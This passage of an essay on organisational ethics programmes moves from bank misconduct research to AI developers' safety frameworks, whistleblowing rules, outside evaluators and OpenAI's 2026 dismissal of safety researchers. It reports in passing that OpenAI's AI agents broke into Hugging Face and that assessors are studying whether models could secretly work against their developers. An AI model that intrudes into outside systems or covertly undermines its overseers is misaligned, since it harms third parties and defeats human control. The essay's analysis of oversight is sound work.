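Organisations can also penalise misconduct unevenly. Honda (2025), in *Financial Adviser Misconduct and Labor Market Penalties*, used records of US advisers from 2008 to 2018 and found racial disparities, but no gender gap, in how misconduct affected their careers. An employee who sees one colleague dismissed and another forgiven for the same offence has reason to doubt that the policy will be enforced as written. Counting a programme's components would not distinguish a policy enforced evenly from one enforced unevenly.

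### When companies adopt a programme and do not carry it out

In *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk*, MacLean, Litzky and Holderness (2015) studied 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Where organisations had adopted ethics programmes without putting them into practice, which researchers call decoupling, employees behaved less ethically and were less likely to see the programme as legitimate. They were also more cynical about the organisation and more likely to feel that it had broken the psychological contract, the unwritten promises that employees believe their employer has made.

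A hypothetical bank shows how one of these could lead to the next. The bank publishes a code and promises to protect anyone who reports a colleague. An adviser reports a top seller for misleading customers, hears nothing for months and then sees the seller receive a bonus. The adviser concludes that the reporting line is a sham and no longer sees the programme as legitimate. Because the bank had promised to act, the adviser also feels betrayed. The next time managers talk about integrity, or about pay and promotion, the adviser assumes that they are insincere. To the adviser, following the code now seems to mean earning less than the seller to obey a rule that the bank itself ignores.

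MacLean and colleagues found strong support for a link between decoupling and each of the four outcomes, but this does not show which came first. The influence could also run the other way, since cynical employees may dismiss a good programme as existing only for show. A study with 182 respondents can reliably detect correlations of about 0.2 or more, but it could miss weaker ones.

The study also compared programmes that organisations had carried out to different degrees, so it supports carrying out an existing programme but does not show that a paper programme is worse than none. The closest evidence for that is still the experiments in which weak sanctions increased cheating. Kaptein's survey may not count against it, even though organisations with programmes did better on average and some of those programmes must have existed only on paper. Employees may never have heard of a reporting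 line that exists only on paper, and a survey of employees would then record it as missing.

Decrinis, in *Means versus Ends in Business Ethics*, distinguishes this kind of decoupling from another, in which an organisation carries out its policy but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. The branches that held weekly discussions are an example of the second kind, because they did what the programme required and customers still received poor advice. Decrinis builds on the idea that preventing one kind can encourage the other where nobody understands well what works. If a regulator checks that every bank gives the same annual course, for instance, banks will give it but may stop looking for training that suits their own problems. Such training may matter to employees. In surveys by ECI (2017), an American ethics and compliance association, those who had taken company training generally viewed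 it positively but stressed that it had to apply to their work.

Rasche and Gilbert (2015), in *Decoupling Responsible Management Education*, argue that business schools will adopt responsible management policies without practising them when they lack resources, when powerful staff resist, when outside demands conflict, or when the demands are so vague that nobody is likely to notice. All four conditions could easily occur in a bank. A compliance department may have too few people to investigate reports, the highest-earning traders may refuse to cooperate, and shareholders may want sales growth that the regulator's rules would slow. A requirement to "promote an ethical culture" is so vague that almost any course would satisfy it. Rasche and Gilbert offer these conditions as theory and wrote about schools, so their importance in banks is untested.

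A company's motives are a poor guide to whether its ethics programme exists only on paper. Chaves (2022) describes how the Brazilian state-controlled oil company Petrobras used its ethics and compliance programme to repair its legitimacy after a corruption scandal. The programme might also have made bribery harder, even if critics could fairly say that the company was concerned with appearances. Candidates for the Series 66 exam had an equally self-interested reason to study ethics, since they needed the licence, and those who had to study more of it behaved better for years. The charge that programmes are cosmetic is strongest against those that require little of anyone, such as a code that managers ignore or a course that nobody can fail.

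## The rules that safety teams at AI developers work under

Safety staff at frontier AI developers also work under written rules that could change conduct or, like some banks' ethics programmes, have little effect in practice. Banks answer to long-established regulators, but the AI companies recently wrote most of their safety rules themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind later published their own.

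A safety framework sets out the tests, safeguards and decisions a model requires, based on what it can do. For example, if a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer might require filters that block such help and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The safety team tests the model and judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but other people decide whether to release it.

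### Who decides on a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "high" and "critical" capability levels for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the critical level needs them during development too. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

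The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels". When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must find the argument adequate before the model's general release.

Anthropic's framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi considers three parts of the current version most important: a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, a published roadmap of safety goals, and approval of major capability advances by senior officers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Since April 2026, it can also request outside reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers (Anthropic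 2026, version history).

None of the three frameworks gives an ordinary member of a safety team a veto. A researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous has to persuade senior people who are also responsible for revenue and for keeping up with competitors. Even under a detailed framework, much therefore depends on whether managers and colleagues welcome such objections.

### Reporting a breach

Anthropic has a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its framework, and the policy forbids retaliation. The first published version let staff report anonymously through an outside company's software. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) points out that this version was not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic had not published the documents that covered other misconduct. An update posted in March 2026 added more channels and a way to ask informally about a possible breach, so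 a researcher who is unsure whether a late test breaks the rules can now ask without accusing a colleague.

The usefulness of a channel for reporting breaches of a safety framework depends on the framework's rules. If they leave a decision to executives' judgement, a researcher who thinks the executives decided badly may have no breach to report.

At OpenAI, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which includes an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. Google staff can use the company's general ethics helpline, and Google's code of conduct also bans retaliation.

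Confidentiality agreements can discourage reports even where a policy invites them. Until OpenAI removed them in May 2024, its terms required employees to remain silent and let the company revoke stock options already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. An employee who spoke out could therefore have lost a large sum. Anthropic promised in the October 2024 version of its policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Staff at all three companies must still protect trade secrets, which can include the evidence for a safety concern.

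| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Release decision | Senior officers, with the board and Trust for major advances | Leadership, on an internal group's advice | Internal governance body, after a safety case |
| Reporting breaches | Dedicated anonymous channel | General policy with anonymous hotline | Google's general helpline |
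| Retaliation | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Confidentiality | 2024 promise not to silence safety concerns | Dropped terms requiring silence in 2024 | General duty under Google's code of conduct |
| Outside assessors in 2026 | Six METR staff with employee-like access | Four organisations with narrower access | Took part in a METR review early in the year |

### What California's law protects

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers write most of the framework's rules themselves and can change them, but must publish any material change and their reasons within 30 days.

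The law's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The company may not punish an employee for such a report or use a contract to prevent one.

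This definition may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices that a colleague has skipped a safety test. A general California law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking, but skipping a voluntary test may not be illegal. SB 53 also does not protect employees who tell a journalist or an outside assessor, even if the assessor works in the same office.

Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. The monthly updates should help with a common problem in programmes that exist only on paper, where an employee reports a colleague and hears nothing. Anonymity is harder to secure, because in a small safety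 team the details of a report may show who wrote it, for example if only three people saw the test result it describes.

SB 53 may cover less of Anthropic's policy than the company's staff would expect. Anthropic has a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal obligations. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by thezvi, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin says this framework is weaker than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Breaching the voluntary policy therefore does not necessarily break the law. Anthropic also shared a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law.

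In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, whose AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as alleging an "internal culture" that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He counted 80 incidents that he said showed a loss of control.

### Evidence of a healthy risk culture

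The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission gained powers to enforce in August 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

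The code gives seven examples of evidence for such a culture:

- Leaders explain the company's framework to staff.
- Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about serious risks.
- Staff who assess risks have enough independence, and suitable incentives, to judge them without bias.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework.
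- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on what they report.
- The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes the policy easy to find.
- The company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

A company need not produce all seven. It could easily publish a policy and hold an annual briefing, but neither would show how people behave when someone objects to a release. Survey answers and records of how the company handled reports of concerns are better evidence that its policy is not decoupled from its practice. These must still be interpreted carefully, because a year without reports could mean that staff saw nothing wrong or that they were afraid to speak.

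The survey is also the only item on the list likely to detect pressure from peers. Colleagues can make objecting unpleasant by treating the objector as naive or disloyal, without any manager retaliating. The survey would be more useful with separate questions about colleagues and managers, because asking staff only whether they feel comfortable would not reveal which group was the cause.

### Outside assessors and what they can publish

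Staff may speak more freely to someone whose career does not depend on the company. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic did this in October, when it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams.

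METR can publish its findings about risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions within narrow categories, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the withheld information. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though Anthropic may share details when the stakes are high enough.

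These terms do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report, needs permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the regulator, and the bank cannot choose them or end the arrangement, whereas Anthropic chose METR. The comparison would be closer if a public authority selected the evaluators and set their terms.

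OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, each with a narrower task:

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
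| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that a team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months. If an engineer tells the team that OpenAI skipped a test, Apollo can publish this with independent proof or formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, though readers might not learn what information was missing.

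Reaching the engineer may also be difficult. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak to Apollo, and if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, so employees who are not on the list cannot speak to Apollo privately. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that it expects to deepen the arrangements and that the field has no common standards yet.

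Anthropic, by contrast, encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR is therefore better placed to learn about informal norms, such as whether people expect a safety objection to damage someone's career, though this depends on staff believing the invitation is sincere. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed saw its programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

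OpenAI's terms provide one way to bypass its managers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which Transluce takes no payment. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. Those findings will include results on unreleased models that the public will not see.

Google took part in a pilot review of AI agents used inside four developers, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR states in the report that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted. Google also signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations with Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

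### Anthropic rewrites its pause commitments

Anthropic's policy had gone through eight versions by the end of May 2026. In October 2024 the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushed tests were worse. That reason may be sound, but the company relaxed the deadline after missing it.

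The change in February 2026 was much larger. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to hold back a model if it could not put the required safeguards in place. The October 2024 version had kept that commitment but made an exception for when a rival had gone ahead without equivalent protection. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company would no longer stop developing a model it classed as dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

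Anthropic attributed the change to the speed of AI development and the lack of federal consensus on regulation. It had hoped that its policy would encourage other companies to adopt similar ones and eventually inform the law, but judged that this had only partly worked. Other developers had written frameworks and California had passed SB 53, but governments were moving slowly and experts still disagreed about how dangerous particular models were. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic, thought that specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred ambitious goals.

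The argument depends on the difference between total and added risk. Suppose a rival's model already creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and Anthropic's would raise it to 1.1 per cent. Holding back would avoid only 0.1 percentage points of risk and might leave less careful companies in the lead. But if five developers each add 0.1 points for the same reason, the total rises to 1.5 per cent. Anthropic's risk reports are supposed to cover the total as well as its own contribution, which would at least make such an increase visible.

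In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises in its old policy that others had relied on, and so made future agreements between developers harder. Some outsiders concluded that no developer's voluntary safety commitment is worth much. Thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before acting on it, but calls the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

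The revision weakened safety staff's ability to oppose going ahead by citing a rule that required a halt, so they now have to rely more on persuading executives that halting is wise. If competitive pressure leads their colleagues to favour release, a dissenter may be in much the same position as Koetz and Hudson's Alex when the code was vague and the other managers kept their gifts.

Anthropic can still choose to stop, and in April it added a sentence to the policy making this explicit. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that on 30 November Amodei announced the company had delayed early training of its next model from November to January and paused general releases of new advanced models. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. The delay could last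 longer if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

The delay is evidence against the claim that Anthropic will never let safety interfere with its business plans. Amodei called such delays costly, although Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. It would be a harder test if a competitor released a better model during the pause, and Anthropic's own management would still decide whether to keep waiting.

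Amodei also wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The policy researcher Peter Wildeford had argued in response to version 3.0 that Anthropic's experiment in voluntary self-governance would largely have failed if the company did not follow the rules it recommended for the whole industry. A 14-day wait is better than none, but it falls well short of that standard.

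## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI's policies forbid retaliation against staff who report safety concerns and limit what staff may do with sensitive information. In the autumn of 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled such information. The researchers say they followed normal practice at the company and believe it dismissed them because of their work on safety.

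### The leak inquiry

All three had studied whether people can check an AI model's behaviour by reading the reasoning it writes before answering. In August 2026 Balesni and others at OpenAI drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. It resembled an earlier proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. METR brought in Greenblatt to help read the logs, so both Korbak and Balesni had reasons to talk to him.

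On 1 September the news site The Information published an article claiming that a new technique had made OpenAI's Astra model more powerful but less open about its reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI began to look for the source. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times, reports that security staff questioned the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of the researchers had set their messages to Greenblatt on the encrypted app Signal to disappear. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt of the leak. Greenblatt denies it, and the three researchers deny being the source.

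A week later OpenAI called the three researchers to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October, the day the Wall Street Journal first reported them.

### The letter of 8 October

Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, and published the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, on 8 October. In it, they say that they acted within "the working norms of the time". They argue that if conduct that was normal in September could end a career in October, their former colleagues can only guess what OpenAI allows.

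Each of them had a different explanation to answer:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but not what he had done wrong. Talking to METR was his job, he replies, and OpenAI was still working out its policies for the investigation while it was under way.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. According to him, he had permission to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
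- Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she says that IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, she says, and told the executive within minutes.

All three say they never received a written explanation. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside assessors, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups.

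### OpenAI's reply

On 9 October, OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" (full statement in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). It denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but evidently did not regard the researchers' conduct as one.

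OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access in itself. It is unclear whether OpenAI objected to how she used the access or to something else.

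OpenAI also said it agreed with the letter's recommendations. thezvi points out that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

### Information that OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private. There can be good legal and ethical reasons for that, and a company that might face a lawsuit has a further reason to say little. But privacy does not explain why the researchers themselves received nothing in writing, if that is what happened. As Fakti.bg's *OpenAI уволни трима изследователи заради чувствителна информация* notes, OpenAI has neither published the full results of its investigation nor named the rules that the researchers broke. The public also does not know:

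- what information they mishandled, and who received it
- what the further breach of trust was
- when the violations took place, and whether all three broke the same policies
- exactly what Balesni's managers had allowed him to share, and by what means
- whether the investigation found The Information's source
- whether other employees did the same things, and what happened to them.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

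### A formal rule and a claimed norm

OpenAI relies on a formal rule that staff must handle sensitive information through established procedures. Korbak and Balesni appeal to an informal norm under which safety researchers talk often and freely with trusted outsiders and use their own judgement about details. The rule and the norm may have existed at the same time. Even a clearly written ban on sharing confidential information can leave an employee unsure what to tell an investigator whom the company has invited in.

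Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure that outside groups could not see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Korbak may have known exactly what limits Glaese had set and broken them, or the limits may have kept changing while he was doing his job.

A defence based on workplace norms is stronger if managers approved of the practice than if it was merely common. Balesni says that he had permission and checked with his managers. He and OpenAI could both be telling the truth, because permission to talk to Greenblatt would not necessarily have included permission to use Signal. Korbak defends disappearing messages by saying that people throughout Silicon Valley regard them as basic security, but that is weak evidence that OpenAI approved them. Wang's case hardly involves a norm, because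 nobody claims that OpenAI staff usually read executives' email. It depends on how many messages she opened and why.

The norm may also have been changing. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report, describes a research culture with roots in academia, where scientists discuss their work openly. Some staff had warned for years that this openness made OpenAI's secrets easy to steal. In July 2026 security researchers used an AI model to get into some of OpenAI's internal systems, and in August an executive moved a quarter of the production engineers to security work. A company in that position has good reason to enforce rules it previously overlooked. Whether it was fair to dismiss people for following the old practice would depend on what OpenAI had told them about the change.

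The buyers who keep suppliers' wine profit from ignoring their code, whereas OpenAI has not publicly accused the researchers of seeking personal gain. The researchers' motives would affect how severely OpenAI should have treated them, but a leaked design could help a competitor whatever the reason for the leak.

### What colleagues could learn

If OpenAI's account is right, its staff have learned that the company enforces its confidentiality rules even against respected researchers with access to the board. They have also learned that they can still criticise its safety work if they keep its secrets. This should strengthen the formal system, because employees who had seen others ignore the rules without consequence would now expect a penalty.

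According to the researchers, staff have learned that OpenAI may dismiss people who press it on safety or work closely with outsiders, and that its ban on retaliation offers little protection. SB 53 would not protect them either if they confided in an outside assessor. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Wang's worry that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on".

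Staff can learn the right lesson from the dismissals only if they know what their colleagues did wrong. Suppose employees have 100 conversations a month with outside safety researchers, and four break the confidentiality policy. If OpenAI explains the violation, staff can stop those four and keep the other 96. If they know only that people who talked to outsiders lost their jobs, they may cut both kinds of conversation by half, which would end 48 legitimate conversations and leave two violations. So even if OpenAI enforced a sound rule for honest reasons, the dismissals could still have discouraged work it wants staff to do.

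Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were already afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. His evidence is second-hand and he has a stake in the dispute, but frightened colleagues are unlikely to speak publicly about their fear. An anonymous survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence, especially if the company had asked the same questions before October.

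The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. That has not happened, and OpenAI chose METR as one of its assessors in November. But in a post quoted by thezvi, Balesni recalled that in his last week at OpenAI he had seen assessors negotiating for small improvements in access, despite Altman's promise.

The November agreements provide some of the clear rules requested in the letter. For example, staff can now find out whether OpenAI has approved them to speak to Apollo Research. The agreements do not cover informal conversations with someone like Greenblatt.

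### Evidence that would distinguish the accounts

Several kinds of record could show whether OpenAI enforced a clear rule or punished people under an unclear one.

| Evidence | Would suggest a clear rule | Would suggest an unclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| Policies in force at the time | They specified which channels and details staff could share | They were vague, or OpenAI wrote them later |
| Messages with managers | Managers set limits that the researchers exceeded | Managers knew of the conduct and did not object |
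| Earlier warnings | OpenAI had told the researchers to stop | The first warning was the dismissal |
| Treatment of other staff | OpenAI had penalised the same conduct before | Others had done the same openly without a penalty |

Wang's case needs different evidence. Email records could show whether she opened one of the executive's sensitive messages or many, and whether she reported doing so, as she says she did.

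Some of the evidence may no longer exist. Disappearing messages protect a conversation if a phone is stolen, but they also prevent investigators from checking what was said. If the deleted Signal messages contained no secrets, Korbak and Balesni have lost the best proof of that, but if they did, OpenAI may be unable to show it.

A rule's clarity also doesn't show why a company enforced it, since a company can use a clear rule as a pretext for dismissing a critic or punish someone under a vague rule without caring about their opinions. Evidence about motive would have to come from comparisons. OpenAI's investigators also questioned other people, and it would help to know whether any of them had used Signal in the same way but criticised the company less. The House Democrats' letter mentions two employees who had warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in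 testing. Whether those two kept their jobs and continued to advance would be some evidence for or against the claim that nobody suffers for raising concerns.

That all three were outspoken about safety is weaker evidence of a pretext than it may seem. Investigators who suspected Greenblatt would question the people who talked to him, and many of those would be safety researchers with similar views. Investigators with no interest in anyone's opinions could therefore have reached the same three people.

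### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI had faced a similar dispute in April 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the team working on controlling future superintelligent systems, and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company accused both of leaking information, but that it was unclear what information.

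Aschenbrenner later gave his own account. In 2023 he had written a memo warning that China could steal OpenAI's technology, and he shared it with some board members after a hacker got into the company's internal messages. He says human resources gave him an official warning for this. The main reason OpenAI gave for dismissing him was that he had sent a different document, containing ideas about safety, to three outside researchers about six months earlier. Aschenbrenner too appealed to company norms, saying staff often shared such ideas with outsiders for feedback.

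He also says OpenAI told him that he would have received only a warning for the document if he had not written the security memo. thezvi, in *OpenAI #8*, sees this as retaliation for going to the board, if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate. OpenAI has said the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. By his account, the company acted on a real rule but decided the penalty for another reason, in which case even a clear policy and an undoubted violation would not establish why someone lost their job.

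Wang, Korbak and Balesni all began their latest jobs at OpenAI in 2025 or later, when it was publicly known that the company had already dismissed someone for sharing a document with outside researchers, so they had some warning that OpenAI might not accept common practice as a defence. But if managers kept encouraging close work with outsiders after 2024, staff could reasonably have concluded that such contact was acceptable as long as they removed any secrets first.

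The two cases also differ in what OpenAI explained. Aschenbrenner says the company told him exactly which act led to his dismissal, and his account of that conversation hurt its reputation. thezvi suggests that this experience may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals. If explaining a dismissal hurts a company's reputation, the company has a reason to say less next time, even if its staff then find the rules harder to understand.

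### The non-disparagement agreements

In spring 2024, OpenAI was also in dispute with former employees over exit terms that tied their equity to their silence. VCPost's *Former OpenAI Workers Issue Stark Warning* (2024) reports that Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and did not intend to. OpenAI acknowledged that the terms were inappropriate when it dropped them.

A penalty can silence people even if the company never imposes it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, said he gave up equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Others in his position may have kept their equity and said nothing, and they could not have known that OpenAI would never enforce the terms. The 2024 threat was at least specific, and former employees had the wording. In 2026 OpenAI's staff know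 that three colleagues lost their jobs, but they may not know which conduct to avoid.

Written terms also made the earlier dispute easier to resolve. Outsiders could read what OpenAI had asked people to sign, and the company could correct the problem by changing the terms and releasing people from the old ones. An informal norm about talking to outside researchers has no agreed wording. Establishing what it was would require OpenAI to publish the policies that applied in September 2026, and current staff to feel able to describe how people worked in practice.

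## Resignations and joint appeals by AI company staff in 2026

An employee who thinks their AI company is taking too much risk can continue the assigned work, object internally or leave. Colleagues may infer from each choice what is normal. In 2026, some staff at the leading developers resigned, others pressed their executives to slow down, and more than a thousand signed a public appeal and kept their jobs.

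### The February resignations

Mrinank Sharma, the head of safeguards research at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 9 February. He wrote that "the world is in peril", and Scripps News reports that he had found it hard to ensure that the organisation's principles really guided its actions. This resembles a complaint about decoupling, although it concerns values rather than a particular rule. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reports that he was leaving partly to write poetry, so disagreement with Anthropic may have been only one of his reasons.

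Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in the same week. She feared that advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also just dissolved its mission alignment team, whose task was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Sharma and Hitzig worked for different companies and objected to different things, so the timing is poor evidence that one resignation prompted the other.

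### A petition that executives also signed

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

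On 28 July, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the petition's list of signatories, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 names, including 533 people who worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The petition's page listed 1,171 signatories on 29 July. The count later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Willison, and Jasmine Wang, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, put it at 1,386.

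The petition page did not give the share of staff who had signed. In a post quoted by thezvi, Wang guessed that it was 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at frontier developers. That would imply a workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000, but it is unclear which employees to count. The signatories include a recruiter at Anthropic and an engineer in Meta's virtual reality division. If everyone in such jobs is counted, the total includes a great many other employees of Google and Meta, and the share is much smaller.

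Signing was also a weak form of dissent, because employees who signed were agreeing with senior management, at least on this request. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from both companies.

The signatories had different aims. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). But Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". People with either view could sign the petition because its request was modest, so the number of signatures does not show how many employees would support halting work at their own company.

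John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. Something is common knowledge when people know it and also know that others know it. Someone who had worried alone about the pace of development could now see that hundreds of colleagues had signed. Showing people those signatures is much like telling the buyers who accept wine that most of their department disapproves.

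In the 28 July copy, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, were anonymous. Some may have feared their employer, but senior executives also signed, so others may only have wanted to avoid attention from strangers or future employers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had also signed the petition, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, writing that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and had joined Anthropic from OpenAI earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety.

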